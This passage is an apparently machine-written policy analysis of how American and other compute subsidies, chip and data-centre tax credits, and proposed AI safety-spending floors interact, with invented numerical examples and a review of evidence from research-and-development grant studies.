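# How compute subsidies and required safety spending interact in AI markets

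## The subsidies, the safety-spending rules and the market for AI compute

In AI policy, compute means the chips, data centres and rented cloud time that developers use to train and run AI models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that compute suits policy better than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. A large data centre is hard to hide, chips are easy to count, and a seller can refuse to ship them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Governments have acted on compute for years, mostly by making it cheaper. They pay part of the cost of chip factories, waive taxes on data centres and give researchers free or discounted computer time.

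Newer proposals concern how developers use their compute. Some of it goes to capability research, which makes models more powerful, and some to safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. In October 2026, California state senator Josh Becker put forward a bill that would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). A legal minimum like this is called a spending floor.

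The subsidies and a safety-spending floor would reach the same few companies. A subsidy lowers the price of chips, whether they are used for safety or capabilities work, while a floor changes how a developer divides its chips without adding any. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this division and assumes that a developer starts by giving 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to paying customers. Extra safety compute then has to come from capability research or from serving customers. But the model takes the growth of total compute as given, even though a subsidy is meant to change that total.

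### Where public support enters the supply chain

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Splitting the first layer further helps when looking at subsidies, because making an AI chip depends on several industries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces three critical components: the logic wafers that do the calculating, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. The table leaves out data tools, where hardware subsidies play little part.

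| Stage | Some of the firms | Main public support at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment | ASML | Investment tax credits and grants for factories |
| Chip making and packaging | TSMC | Investment tax credits and grants for factories |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Investment tax credits and grants for factories |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | General tax relief for research |
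| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | Fast write-offs, state and local tax exemptions, public land, quicker permits |
| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, university labs | Research tax relief; for smaller players, compute vouchers and public clusters |
| Users | Businesses, households, agencies | Little direct support; lower prices if savings travel this far |

The United States subsidises the top of the chain through a tax credit and a grant programme. The credit is for investment in plants whose main purpose is to make semiconductors or the machines that make them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) notes that a company can choose to receive it as a direct payment, so a manufacturer with no tax bill benefits too. The rate began at 25 percent and is now 35 percent for projects that break ground by the end of 2026, according to the text of the tax code that PolicyRisk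 reproduces. The grant programme is worth $39 billion, and The Tax Adviser's *The CHIPS Act's semiconductor production credit* describes it as a competitive process covering fabrication, packaging, materials and equipment. Any plant that meets the definition gets the credit, but officials choose who gets a grant and can, at least in principle, turn down a project that would go ahead without one.

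Data centres also benefit from fast tax write-offs. A business normally deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable profit over several years, as the equipment ages. A fast write-off lets it deduct the same total sooner, so it pays its tax later and can use the money in the meantime. Since 2025 federal law has permanently allowed businesses to deduct the full cost in the first year for property with a useful life of 15 years or less, and equipment can make up as much as 70 percent of a data centre's cost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers*.

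States also subsidise data centres. CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) counts forty states that do so, most often through a sales tax exemption, and estimates that Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion a year in revenue. Miller (2026), in *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, finds 37, but counts only incentives written specifically for data centres. In 32 of those states, a project must reach a minimum investment of between $5 million and $500 million, which steers the subsidies towards large sites. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict the subsidies. Eight states passed such a bill, though CBPP found that only Maine abolished all of its subsidies.

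Some support takes forms other than tax breaks. Chen's *The Big AI State*, a 2026 brief from the research institute Data & Society, lists federal land, lighter environmental review, financial assistance and government shareholdings in supply-chain firms.

Other subsidies aim to share computing capacity rather than build it. A compute voucher is a credit that a university or start-up can spend on cloud time, and a public cluster is a group of machines that the state owns or pays for and opens to chosen users. The European Union's AI Factories and the United Kingdom's Compute Roadmap are examples of this kind of support. Frost and colleagues link them to a wish for "sovereign AI", meaning national capacity that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

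Because support enters at so many points, it accumulates. A chip from an American factory may cost less to produce because of the investment credit, then qualify for an immediate write-off when a cloud company installs it, and also be exempt from sales tax. Stacked subsidies like these are two or more public supports for the same investment or for successive stages of its supply chain. It is harder to tell who ends up with the money, because the stages are not separate companies. Frost and colleagues found that the large listed American AI firms each operated in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and in three or four more recently. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell little compute or cloud capacity to others and obtain much of theirs through partnerships, so hardware subsidies reach them largely through the prices other companies charge.

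### Paying for safety, requiring it, or making other support depend on it

Governments can subsidise safety research. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a tax credit for safety and security research that would expire after ten years. Eligible work includes alignment (getting systems to act on human values) and interpretability, but also data privacy and fairness, which many companies already fund for other reasons. This gives companies a reason to relabel existing work so that it qualifies. The proposal's maintenance-of-effort rule partly guards against this by requiring a developer's qualifying investment to exceed what it spent on the same areas the year before.

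A government can also require safety spending. Becker's proposal would set a floor as a share of research, with public reporting and independent verification. There are voluntary precedents. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, and that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A floor matters only where it is binding, meaning that it makes a company spend more than it otherwise would. For example, a 10 percent floor binds a developer that spends 5 percent but not one that already spends 12 percent.

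The remaining route, conditional funding, ties public support to obligations. The think tank IFP proposes Special Compute Zones, where the federal government would help AI companies build and would ask for strong security in return. IFP bases this on the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. A company that bears this tax alone falls behind its rivals, and public help can make up the difference. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) call for basic safety and security conditions in the approvals for AI infrastructure. The legal form is familiar, since states already attach conditions to data centre tax breaks, but the minimum investments that Miller lists concern the size of the project, not the conduct of its tenants.

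*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises work by three researchers, including Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. They modelled developers who race to build an advanced system and divide their resources between safety and performance. Three policies did more for safety than compute subsidies that developers could use as they liked: discounts on safety inputs alone, subsidies for developers whose plans meet a safety threshold, and penalties for developers who miss the threshold. The threshold subsidies and penalties could do much better than the discounts, both in safety gained and in cost. The result is theoretical and relies on an auditor who can tell from a spending plan how safe the outcome will be. Because the model's threshold is a level of safety rather than a sum of money, the result supports requirements and conditions in general more than a spending floor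 in particular.

### Two market failures and Tinbergen's rule

Economists usually justify such policies by pointing to a market failure, where companies pursuing their own profit leave something worthwhile undone. Two such failures apply here.

Lawfare argues for public compute on the grounds that universities produce public goods, which nobody can be kept from using and which one person's use does not diminish. The producers therefore capture little of the return and need outside money. Safety research is often a public good too. Suppose a method for detecting deception in models costs $10 million to develop and is worth $6 million to the developer and $9 million to its competitors once published. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but no single company will pay for the method. Companies have more reason to fund such research when customers reward safety directly. Gertz and Kilcrease expect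 government and business customers to be more cautious than consumers, and are particularly concerned about models that companies use only internally, because no customer is watching those.

Accidents are the other failure, because their costs fall on people outside the company. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $20 million. A $50 million precaution that removes the danger is therefore worthwhile for society but not for the company. (The figures in both examples are invented.) Research grants do little to fix this, since a company can take the money and still release a dangerous product.

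Governments provide much of the subsidy money in the supply chain for neither of these reasons. Chip credits are meant to bring factories to the United States, and Chen reports that government leaders see a shortage of data centres as a threat to national and economic security. So governments want more compute at home, and some also want a larger share of it to go to safety. These are two aims, and the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed in the 1950s that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments.

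A small calculation with made-up numbers shows why. A developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 5 for safety. The government wants 120 units in total and 12 for safety. A subsidy generous enough to raise the total to 120 leaves the developer's 5 percent share alone, so safety gets 6. No other subsidy rate helps, because with a constant share every outcome lies on the line

safety compute = 0.05 × total compute,

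and the target does not. Add a floor of 10 percent and the target comes within reach: a tenth of 120 is 12.

The two laws give the government two instruments only if the spending floor binds. A 4 percent floor would not, because developers would already be spending at least that much on safety, and the government would be back on the same line with only the subsidy to adjust. Even when the floor binds, the government has to set it and the subsidy together. A developer that must put a tenth of its chips into work it values less may buy fewer chips, say 110 instead of 120. Safety then gets 11 units instead of 12, and the subsidy has to rise to make up the shortfall. Conditional funding can combine both instruments in one law, because it has a rate and a threshold, but it applies only to companies that accept the money.

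### How to tell what a policy adds

Suppose a developer would spend $100 million on compute without any help, and spends $110 million once the government refunds 20 percent. (These numbers, and those in the next three paragraphs, are again made up.) The refund costs the treasury $22 million. Additionality, the extra spending that the policy causes, is $10 million. The first $100 million is inframarginal spending, meaning it would have happened anyway, so the $20 million refunded on it raises the developer's profit without changing its decision. After the refund, the developer has spent $88 million of its own money instead of $100 million. This replacement of $12 million of private money with public money is called crowding out. Crowding out can also happen between companies, such as when one developer publishes $5 million worth of safety research and a competitor cuts $3 million from its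 own programme.

Some evidence suggests that much of the present support is inframarginal, meaning that it subsidises investment that would happen anyway. Chen argues that AI data centres have no shortage of private capital and that federal policy mainly makes the returns more certain. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines. Neither observation measures how much investment the subsidies add, but companies willing to finance their suppliers' factories seem unlikely to need a tax break to invest.

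Pass-through is the share of a subsidy that lowers the buyer's net price. If a buyer gets $20 off every $100 of cloud time and the provider then raises its price to $112, the buyer pays $92, and pass-through is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. Sellers can keep more of the subsidy when they cannot quickly increase production, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI.

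Two policies are complements if each raises the other's effect, and substitutes if each lowers it. Suppose a research grant alone adds 4 units of safety compute and a safety-spending floor alone adds 3. The two policies are complements if together they add more than 7 units, and substitutes if they add fewer. If they add exactly 7, they do not interact.

### What evidence there is

No country appears to have combined a compute subsidy with a minimum requirement for safety spending. The closest case is California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers of advanced AI to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and calls for a public computing cluster. It therefore includes both compute support and safety duties, but the duties concern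 disclosure, and a developer can meet them without spending any particular amount on research. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require published safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports, according to a summary by Capitol Releases.

California may go further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the state's governor that include a cap on the compute a company may devote to having AI systems do AI research. The cap would limit one kind of capabilities compute without setting a minimum for safety spending, so a developer could still give the rest of its compute to customers. Neither these recommendations nor Becker's proposal is law yet. If Becker's bill passes, it may create the first real combination of a compute subsidy and a safety-spending rule without anyone having planned it, because the developers it covers already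 run their models in data centres that benefit from federal write-offs.

Until then, the evidence comes from formal models and other industries. Formal models can combine any set of policies, but their results depend on their assumptions; Gan describes the numerical results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments. Other industries offer measured results on parts of the problem. Studies of research subsidies test whether grants and tax credits add to private spending or replace it. The closest parallel to combining a subsidy with a required minimum is American biofuel policy, which has required fuel suppliers to blend in a minimum amount of biofuel while tax credits rewarded the same gallons. Health insurers in the United States must spend a minimum share of their premiums on care and quality improvement, so their accounts show how companies respond when a law counts one category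 of spending and not another. Research on capital goods examines whether investment subsidies raise the price of machines. What these policies cover is easier for an inspector to count than safety research, because legitimate safety work, as Gan notes, can also make a model more capable.

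## How several subsidies on the same investment add up

A government that wants to offset the burden of required safety spending by making compute cheaper has to know how much support it already gives. The rates written into law are a poor guide to this, because two subsidies for the same factory may add up in full, overlap or cancel each other. The outcome often depends on a single clause in the tax code or the grant agreement.

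### One project under four rules

Suppose a company builds a chip factory for $1 billion and qualifies for a 20 percent grant and a 35 percent tax credit, which is the real American rate. If the credit applies to the full cost, the company receives $200 million from the grant and $350 million from the credit, for a total of $550 million. If the credit applies only to the $800 million that the grant doesn't cover, the credit falls to $280 million and the total falls to $480 million.

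A government can also cap total aid, say at 40 percent of cost. Since a tax credit is usually automatic, officials would have to cut the grant to $50 million to keep the total at $400 million. The strictest rule subtracts the grant from the credit dollar for dollar. The credit then falls to $150 million, and the company receives $350 million in total, the same as it would have without the grant.

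| Rule | Grant, $m | Credit, $m | Total, $m | Support for one more dollar of cost, if the grant grows with cost | The same, if the grant is a fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on full cost | 200 | 350 | 550 | 55 cents | 35 cents |
| Credit on cost net of the grant | 200 | 280 | 480 | 48 cents | 35 cents |
| Total aid limited to 40 percent | 50 | 350 | 400 | 40 cents | 35 cents |
| Credit reduced by the grant | 200 | 150 | 350 | 35 cents | 35 cents |

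The rules also determine how much total support rises when one subsidy becomes more generous. For the invented factory, the recent rise in the chip credit from 25 to 35 percent adds $100 million if the credit applies to full cost and $80 million if it applies to net cost. Under the 40 percent ceiling it adds nothing, because the grant has to fall from $150 million to $50 million to keep total support within the limit. Once support reaches such a ceiling, each extra dollar of credit replaces a dollar of grant, so a more generous national credit only saves money for whoever pays the grant.

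These totals are all before tax, which reduces the value of the support. American law has generally treated government grants to companies as taxable income since 2017, so at the 21 percent corporate rate the company owes $42 million in tax on the $200 million grant. The credit is tax-free, but it lowers the factory's basis, the cost from which the company calculates its deductions. With $350 million less to deduct, the company pays another $73.5 million in tax over time. The $550 million is then worth $434.5 million, assuming the company has enough profit to use every deduction at once.

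### The last dollar

The last two columns of the table show average and marginal support. Average support is total support divided by the cost of the project, and it ranges from 35 to 55 percent across the four rules. Marginal support is the additional support the company gets for spending one more dollar. If the grant is a fixed sum, marginal support is 35 percent in every row, because buying another machine doesn't increase the grant.

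A grant that pays 20 percent of costs up to a maximum works the same way once it reaches that maximum. Suppose the maximum is $200 million and the company considers expanding its factory from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. The grant pays nothing towards the expansion, so only the credit reduces the company's cost of expanding.

Which of the two figures matters depends on the decision. Building a factory is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so a fixed grant can decide whether it gets built by making the whole project profitable. The number of servers in a data centre is easier to adjust, so the company compares the cost of one more rack with the revenue from it. A fixed grant changes neither amount, however large it is, so it is inframarginal for that choice. Real awards can fall between these two cases. Thomson Reuters' *IRS clarifies tax treatment of CHIPS award recipients* notes that companies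 with federal chip awards must agree to performance milestones, so the money may influence whether a company finishes a phase, even if it doesn't change the cost of an extra machine within that phase.

A ceiling's effect also depends on whether it rises with the project's cost, as the 40 percent limit in the table does. If officials instead fix the limit at $400 million, an extra dollar of cost brings 35 cents more credit and cuts the grant by 35 cents. Average support is still 40 percent, but the company pays the whole extra dollar itself.

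### The yearly cost of using a machine

Credits and grants reduce the price of an investment. Write-offs change when the owner pays tax on the income from it. To compare them, economists use the user cost of capital, which is the income that a machine must earn each year, before tax, to be worth buying. In its standard form it is

c = q × (r + d) × (1 − k − t × z) / (1 − t).

Here q is the price of the machine, r is the return that investors require, and d is the share of its value that the machine loses each year. The credit rate is k and the tax rate is t. The write-off schedule determines z, the present value of the deductions for each dollar of cost, with later deductions discounted for the delay. z is 1 if the owner can deduct the full cost immediately, and lower if the owner has to spread the deductions over several years.

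Suppose a company buys a $100 machine that loses 14 percent of its value a year, and its investors want a 6 percent return. Without taxes, the machine would have to earn $20 a year. With a 21 percent tax and the cost deducted in five equal annual parts, starting immediately, the deductions are worth 89.3 cents per dollar of cost when discounted at 6 percent, and the machine has to earn $20.57 a year. If the company can deduct the whole cost immediately, the deductions are worth the full dollar, and the required earnings return to $20.

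The immediate write-off saves the owner 57 cents a year, while a 35 percent credit on top of it saves $7. Over the machine's life, the company saves $21 in tax whether it deducts the cost immediately or over time, but getting the savings sooner is worth about $2.25 in present value. In effect, the government makes the company an interest-free loan. The gain grows with the interest rate, to about $3.50 at 10 percent, so the write-off is worth more to a company that borrows at high rates than to one that pays from its own cash. A company without taxable profit usually has to carry the deduction forward and loses much of the benefit.

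Whether an immediate write-off is a subsidy is debatable. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, treat it as the removal of a bias against investment. The formula, within its limits, supports them, since the $20 is what the machine would have to earn with no tax. But the write-off is a subsidy compared with a tax system in which deductions follow the machine's actual loss of value. And a company that also deducts the interest on money it borrowed for the machine can be better off than if there were no tax.

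When a credit reduces basis, the owner deducts only the part of the cost that the credit doesn't cover, so t × z in the formula becomes t × z × (1 − k). With a 35 percent credit, the machine has to earn $13.37 a year under the slow schedule and $13 under the fast one. The two subsidies overlap slightly because the credit leaves less cost to write off, so the fast write-off saves 37 cents a year instead of 57.

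The choice of stacking rule affects what the treasury pays, and it may also affect how strongly companies respond to a subsidy. By itself, a grant that pays 20 percent of the cost of every machine lowers the yearly cost from $20 to $16, a fall of 20 percent, assuming an immediate write-off and a taxable grant. If companies already receive a credit on full cost, adding the grant lowers the yearly cost from $13 to $9, a fall of 31 percent. If the credit applies only to net cost, the grant lowers it from $13 to $10.40, again 20 percent. Companies that respond to percentage changes in cost would therefore react more strongly to a grant added to a full-cost credit than to the same grant alone. This is a prediction from a formula, and whether companies behave this way has to be measured.

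### Which governments use which rule

American chip subsidies follow the full-cost rule. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provides both grants and a tax credit. The credit is a percentage of basis, which includes capital expenditures, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. In late 2024 the IRS announced that spending covered by a CHIPS Act grant may still count towards the credit, as The Tax Adviser's *Announcement 2024-40* explains. The basis reduction comes after the credit is calculated and affects only the deductions. The reduction also applies to companies that take the credit as a cash payment, under the Internal Revenue Code's *§48D Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* and the IRS's *Elective Payment of Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* (2024).

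For research, by contrast, the American credit excludes work to the extent that someone else, including a government, has funded it. Under this net-cost rule, a developer that spends $10 million on research and receives a $2 million grant for it can claim the credit on at most $8 million. Canada likewise subtracts government assistance, including provincial research credits, from the spending that qualifies for its federal research credit. When a province raises its credit, the federal one therefore shrinks a little.

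In the United Kingdom, by contrast, subsidised research spending now qualifies in full for tax relief. A small company that took a grant for a research project used to risk losing the more generous of two tax reliefs on it. The government dropped that restriction when it merged the main schemes for accounting periods that began on or after 1 April 2024.

The European Union limits how much State aid a company can receive for the same costs. Its General Block Exemption Regulation lists the aid that member countries may give without asking the European Commission first. Countries can combine several kinds of this aid, but only up to the highest share or amount that the regulation allows for that type of project. A large company's experimental development can generally receive up to 25 percent of its costs, or 40 percent if it meets conditions such as collaborating with other organisations or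 publishing the results widely. The regulation measures aid before tax. However, a tax credit open to every company normally isn't State aid, because it doesn't favour particular firms, so a selective grant and a general credit can together exceed 40 percent.

The Commission has approved aid for the largest chip factories case by case and limited it to the funding gap, the smallest subsidy that would make the project worth building. Any other subsidy narrows that gap and so reduces the aid euro for euro, much as in the table's bottom row.

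A rule that makes a company choose between two subsidies also leads to the bottom row, since the company takes the larger one. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* (2025) describes such a rule for the battery and clean power credits, which data centre owners can claim for their own equipment. Two successive credits, each starting at 30 percent, covered some of the same facilities, but the law forbade claiming both. Within either credit, however, bonuses added up. A combined solar and battery system could earn 10 percentage points for its location, 10 for American materials and up to 20 for serving a low-income area, for a total credit of up to 70 percent. The report dates from June 2025, shortly before Congress restricted these credits.

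Exclusions can even leave a company worse off than if the smaller subsidy didn't exist. The chip credit doesn't cover spending that meets the definition for the 20 percent credit for restoring old buildings. The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs. offer many taxpayer-friendly provisions* points out that this holds whether or not the company claims the restoration credit. So a manufacturer that converts a historic building can lose the 35 percent chip credit on part of the cost and get 20 percent at best. Companies also asked how the chip credit affects other federal credits, but the Treasury and the IRS declined to settle that because it would have meant examining too many other provisions.

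### The American stack in December 2026

The largest federal subsidy in the chain, the Section 48D chip-manufacturing credit, requires construction to start by the end of 2026, a deadline that is now close. In August, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee jointly called for an extension (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn (Republican, Texas) and Mark Kelly (Democrat, Arizona) introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). The bill went to the Finance Committee, and the deadline had not changed by the end of the month.

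An extension could still pass before the new Congress convenes. The Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) lists the credit among several provisions that lawmakers might attach to a government funding bill due by 11 December. It also warns that Democrats may prefer to wait, because they gained seats in the midterms and might get a better deal next year.

A company can meet the deadline by starting significant physical work or by paying or incurring at least 5 percent of the total cost, as Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains. For the $1 billion factory, $50 million in 2026 is enough to secure a $350 million credit later, if the company keeps the project moving. If the cost rises to $1.2 billion, the $50 million is only 4.2 percent and the company could lose the credit. The Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* adds that a project begun in 2026 can enter service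 up to ten years later and still qualify. The subsidy will therefore keep lowering the cost of new chip factories well into the 2030s, even without new legislation.

Cato, a libertarian think tank, wants the credit to lapse. It reports that Congress's scorekeepers first expected the credit to cost $24.3 billion through 2031, and that official figures now imply more than $70 billion. One outside estimate is $205.6 billion, which Cato considers likely too high. Most recipients get much more from the credit than from grants. Intel, for example, recorded $5.4 billion in credits in 2025, seven times its $769 million in grants. The full-cost rule is therefore less expensive than the invented example suggests, because the grant is often a small part of the combined subsidy.

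Cato also argues that most of the credit pays for investment that would have happened anyway. Private spending on building computer, electronic and electrical factories rose from an annual rate of about $7 billion in early 2021 to $45 billion by August 2022, when the CHIPS Act became law. Of the grant money that the researcher Jack Salmon could match to projects, 65 percent went to projects announced before that date. But some companies may have announced plans because they expected the subsidy, and only 27 percent of the matched money went to projects that predate the bill's introduction. Cato replies that the credit excluded spending before enactment, so companies that expected it had a reason to wait. This evidence concerns whether projects started, and it can't show whether a 35 percent discount made the factories bigger.

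The next subsidy is the immediate write-off, also called full expensing. It is open to businesses generally, and the Congressional Research Service found that the federal tax code contained no benefit unique to data centres. Senator Mark Warner has nevertheless proposed to deny it to AI data centres, except those with a high environmental rating. Lautz and his co-authors at the Tax Foundation, who oppose the bill, estimate that it would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 and $6.4 billion in 2030. The gain would then fall to $0.6 billion in 2033 and become a loss of $1.1 billion by 2036.

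For the treasury, this is the loan from the machine example. The revenue continues until 2030 because the estimate assumes data centre investment grows by 20.5 percent a year until then, so each year's delayed deductions exceed the older ones coming due. In the estimate's central case, the bill affects $65 billion of investment in 2027, which means the government collects about 11 cents more per dollar invested that year. The lasting cost is much smaller for a company with plenty of cash, but a company short of cash would bear the full 11 cents.

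State sales tax exemptions lower the price of the machine, q in the formula. If the tax would be 6 percent, the exemption lowers the cost of each server, including replacements, by 6 percent of its pre-tax price. Once a site has reached the minimum investment, the exemption is also a marginal subsidy, because it covers every server, including the last one bought.

The chip credit has a diluted effect on data-centre costs because it applies to chip factories, early in the supply chain. In an invented example, a server sells for $100, of which $5 pays for the factory buildings and tools that made its chips. Even if the chip maker and everyone after it passed on the whole 35 percent credit, the server would cost only $1.75 less. A further 35 percent credit on the server itself would be worth about $34. Together the credits come to $36.14 rather than $36.75, because the second applies to a price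 that the first has already lowered. Subsidies at different stages of the chain therefore follow the net-cost rule without any law requiring it, to the extent that sellers pass them on.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI asked for a credit at the later stage. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and suggested that the administration work with Congress to extend the 35 percent credit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that he named AI data centres, AI server makers, and electrical grid parts such as transformers and the special steel in them. If a server maker's factory, the data centre and its transformers all qualified, the credit would apply at several stages of the same project. The data centre credit would be by far the largest, because only it could apply to the full price of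 the chips, including the designer's profit.

Leddy describes bills that would expand the credit in other ways. One pair would add the materials that chip makers use, and another would clarify that the credit covers chips manufactured in space. SEMI (2025), the trade association for the chip supply chain, supports the first pair, whose House version would also keep the credit until 2031.

### What the stack is worth to a data centre

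*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses a financial model to compare several of these supports by the same measure. It estimates what a new 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth to a large technology company in each of ten countries, defined as the present value of all its future cash flows after the cost of building and equipping it. The estimate for the United States is about $10 billion. The paper then changes one condition at a time.

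| Change for the American data centre | Loss of value, $m | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 | 5.4% |
| Electricity at twice the price | 441 | 4.4% |
| Six-month delay | 353 | 3.5% |
| No state tax incentives | 338 | 3.4% |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 | 1.7% |
| No immediate write-off | 61 | 0.6% |

The state incentives are worth more than five times as much as the immediate write-off. This fits the formula, because an exemption removes a cost permanently, while a write-off only delays a tax payment. The $61 million also reflects the assumption that the owner pays from its own profits and needs a return of only about 6 percent a year above inflation. A developer or cloud company that relies on expensive debt would value the write-off more, provided it has profits to deduct it from.

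If the two losses simply add up, losing both the write-off and the state incentives costs $399 million, less than a year's delay. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections before they offer money. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact amounts. The model discounts cash flows in whole years, so a short extra delay can push a large chip purchase into the next year and make the delay look cheaper than it is, which is why a year's delay doesn't cost twice as much as six months.

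The $10 billion depends heavily on revenue. The model assumes that an hour on one of Nvidia's GB200 chips initially rents for $10, that the chips are busy 70 percent of the time, and that the owner replaces them every four years. It covers twelve years of the data centre's operation, then values what remains at eight times average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. A 5 percent increase in revenue would add about 8.5 percent, or $850 million, to the total, which is more than twice the combined value of the write-off and the state incentives. Rental prices are hard to forecast over twelve years, and a sustained fall would greatly reduce the profit, so the same subsidies would make up a much larger share of it.

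If the model is right, these subsidies rarely determine whether a company builds, but they could easily determine where. A project worth $10 billion with them is still worth about $9.6 billion without them. The United Arab Emirates, the most attractive of the ten countries before accounting for war in the region, was only 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, which is almost exactly what the American state incentives are worth. The gap between two American states with similar power supplies may be even smaller, so one state's exemption can win a project from another without increasing the country's total compute.

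The factory credit does little to help American sites compete for data centres. Chips and servers sell at similar prices around the world, as Phillips-Robins and his colleagues point out, and they make up most of the capital cost. If the credit makes chips cheaper at all, it makes them cheaper for data centres in Finland and India too. The credit OpenAI requested for American data centres would favour domestic sites directly, and at 35 percent of the purchase price it would be far larger than any of the tax breaks in the model.

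In the weeks after the midterms, Congress passed a permitting bill that sets deadlines for environmental reviews and limits the time for lawsuits, according to Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026), which also reports that President Trump has said he will sign it. The bill also requires large data centres to pay the full added cost of supplying their electricity. By Carnegie's figures, opening three months late costs the owner $178 million, and a 25 percent rise in electricity prices costs $110 million. A data centre that opens a few months sooner because of the bill could therefore save more than it pays in extra power costs. One that is waiting for a transformer, which can take more than two years to arrive, would pay more for power without opening any sooner.

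## When grants and tax credits reinforce or replace each other

Stacking rules determine how much money a company can get from two subsidies, but not how much more it invests as a result. No one seems to have measured this effect for AI compute. Economists have measured it for research and development (R&D), where companies often receive a grant and a tax credit in the same year. Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) put tax incentives at about 55 percent of government support for business R&D in OECD countries in 2021, so a company that wins a grant can often claim a credit too.

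### Why a second subsidy can do more or less than the first

In a hypothetical example, a small AI lab wants a $10 million computing cluster but has only $5 million and can't borrow. A grant for 30 percent of the cost would leave it $7 million to pay, and a 25 percent tax credit would leave it $7.5 million, so neither subsidy alone is enough for it to buy the cluster. With both, the lab needs only $4.5 million and buys the cluster, which makes the subsidies complements in this case.

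Small changes in the rules can undo this. If the credit applies only to the part of the cost the grant doesn't cover, it falls to $1.75 million and the lab is $250,000 short. If the credit arrives a year after the purchase, the lab can't use it to pay the supplier unless somebody lends against the credit.

A cloud company that has billions in cash and has already budgeted for the same cluster collects $5.5 million and makes the purchase it had planned, so the support is inframarginal. The company may also add some machines, because the subsidies make each one cheaper. But one subsidy is enough to launch the projects that were almost profitable, which leaves only weaker projects for a further subsidy to support.

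Economists call the lab financially constrained because it has a worthwhile project but can't raise the money for it. There is good evidence that grants help such companies. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2026) found that European grants improved a wide range of company results, in a pattern consistent with easier access to finance. Companies that received only an official "quality stamp" did not improve, so the gains apparently came from the money rather than the endorsement.

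Pless (2021), in *Are “Complementary Policies” Substitutes?*, fits both cases into the formula for the user cost of capital. In the notation used earlier for machines, with a grant that pays a share g of the cost, the user cost per dollar of research is

c = (r + d) × (1 − g − k(g) − t × z) / (1 − t).

The model adds k(g), a tax credit whose value depends on the grant g. When the grant rises by one cent per dollar, the cost c falls in proportion to 1 + k′, where k′ is the resulting change in the credit. If the law excludes grant-funded work from a 25 percent credit, k′ is −0.25 and the lost credit cancels a quarter of the grant's effect on cost. But if the grant lets a constrained company start a project and hire researchers whose wages qualify for the credit, k′ is positive.

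### Two size limits in Britain

Such an interaction is hard to measure because ambitious companies tend to seek every subsidy available. Britain's grants and tax credit had different size limits, which offered a way around this problem. Pless used both limits in a study since published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, and Pless's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025) revises several of the earlier estimates.

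The grants came from Innovate UK, a public agency, which paid small companies up to 70 percent of the cost of industrial research and up to 45 percent of the cost of experimental development. For medium-sized companies, the limits were 60 and 35 percent. A company counted as small if it had fewer than 50 employees and its turnover or assets were below a set limit.

The tax credit let companies deduct more than they spent on research from their taxable profit. In 2014, a company that spent £100 on research could deduct a further £125, which saved it £25 at a 20 percent tax rate. Companies making a loss could get a cash payment instead. The government raised the extra deduction in 2011 and again in 2012, and the credit's average value rose from 20 percent of research spending in 2005–2012 to 27.7 percent in 2013–2017. From 2008, the generous version of the credit was open to companies with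 up to 500 employees, twice the usual British limit for a medium-sized company.

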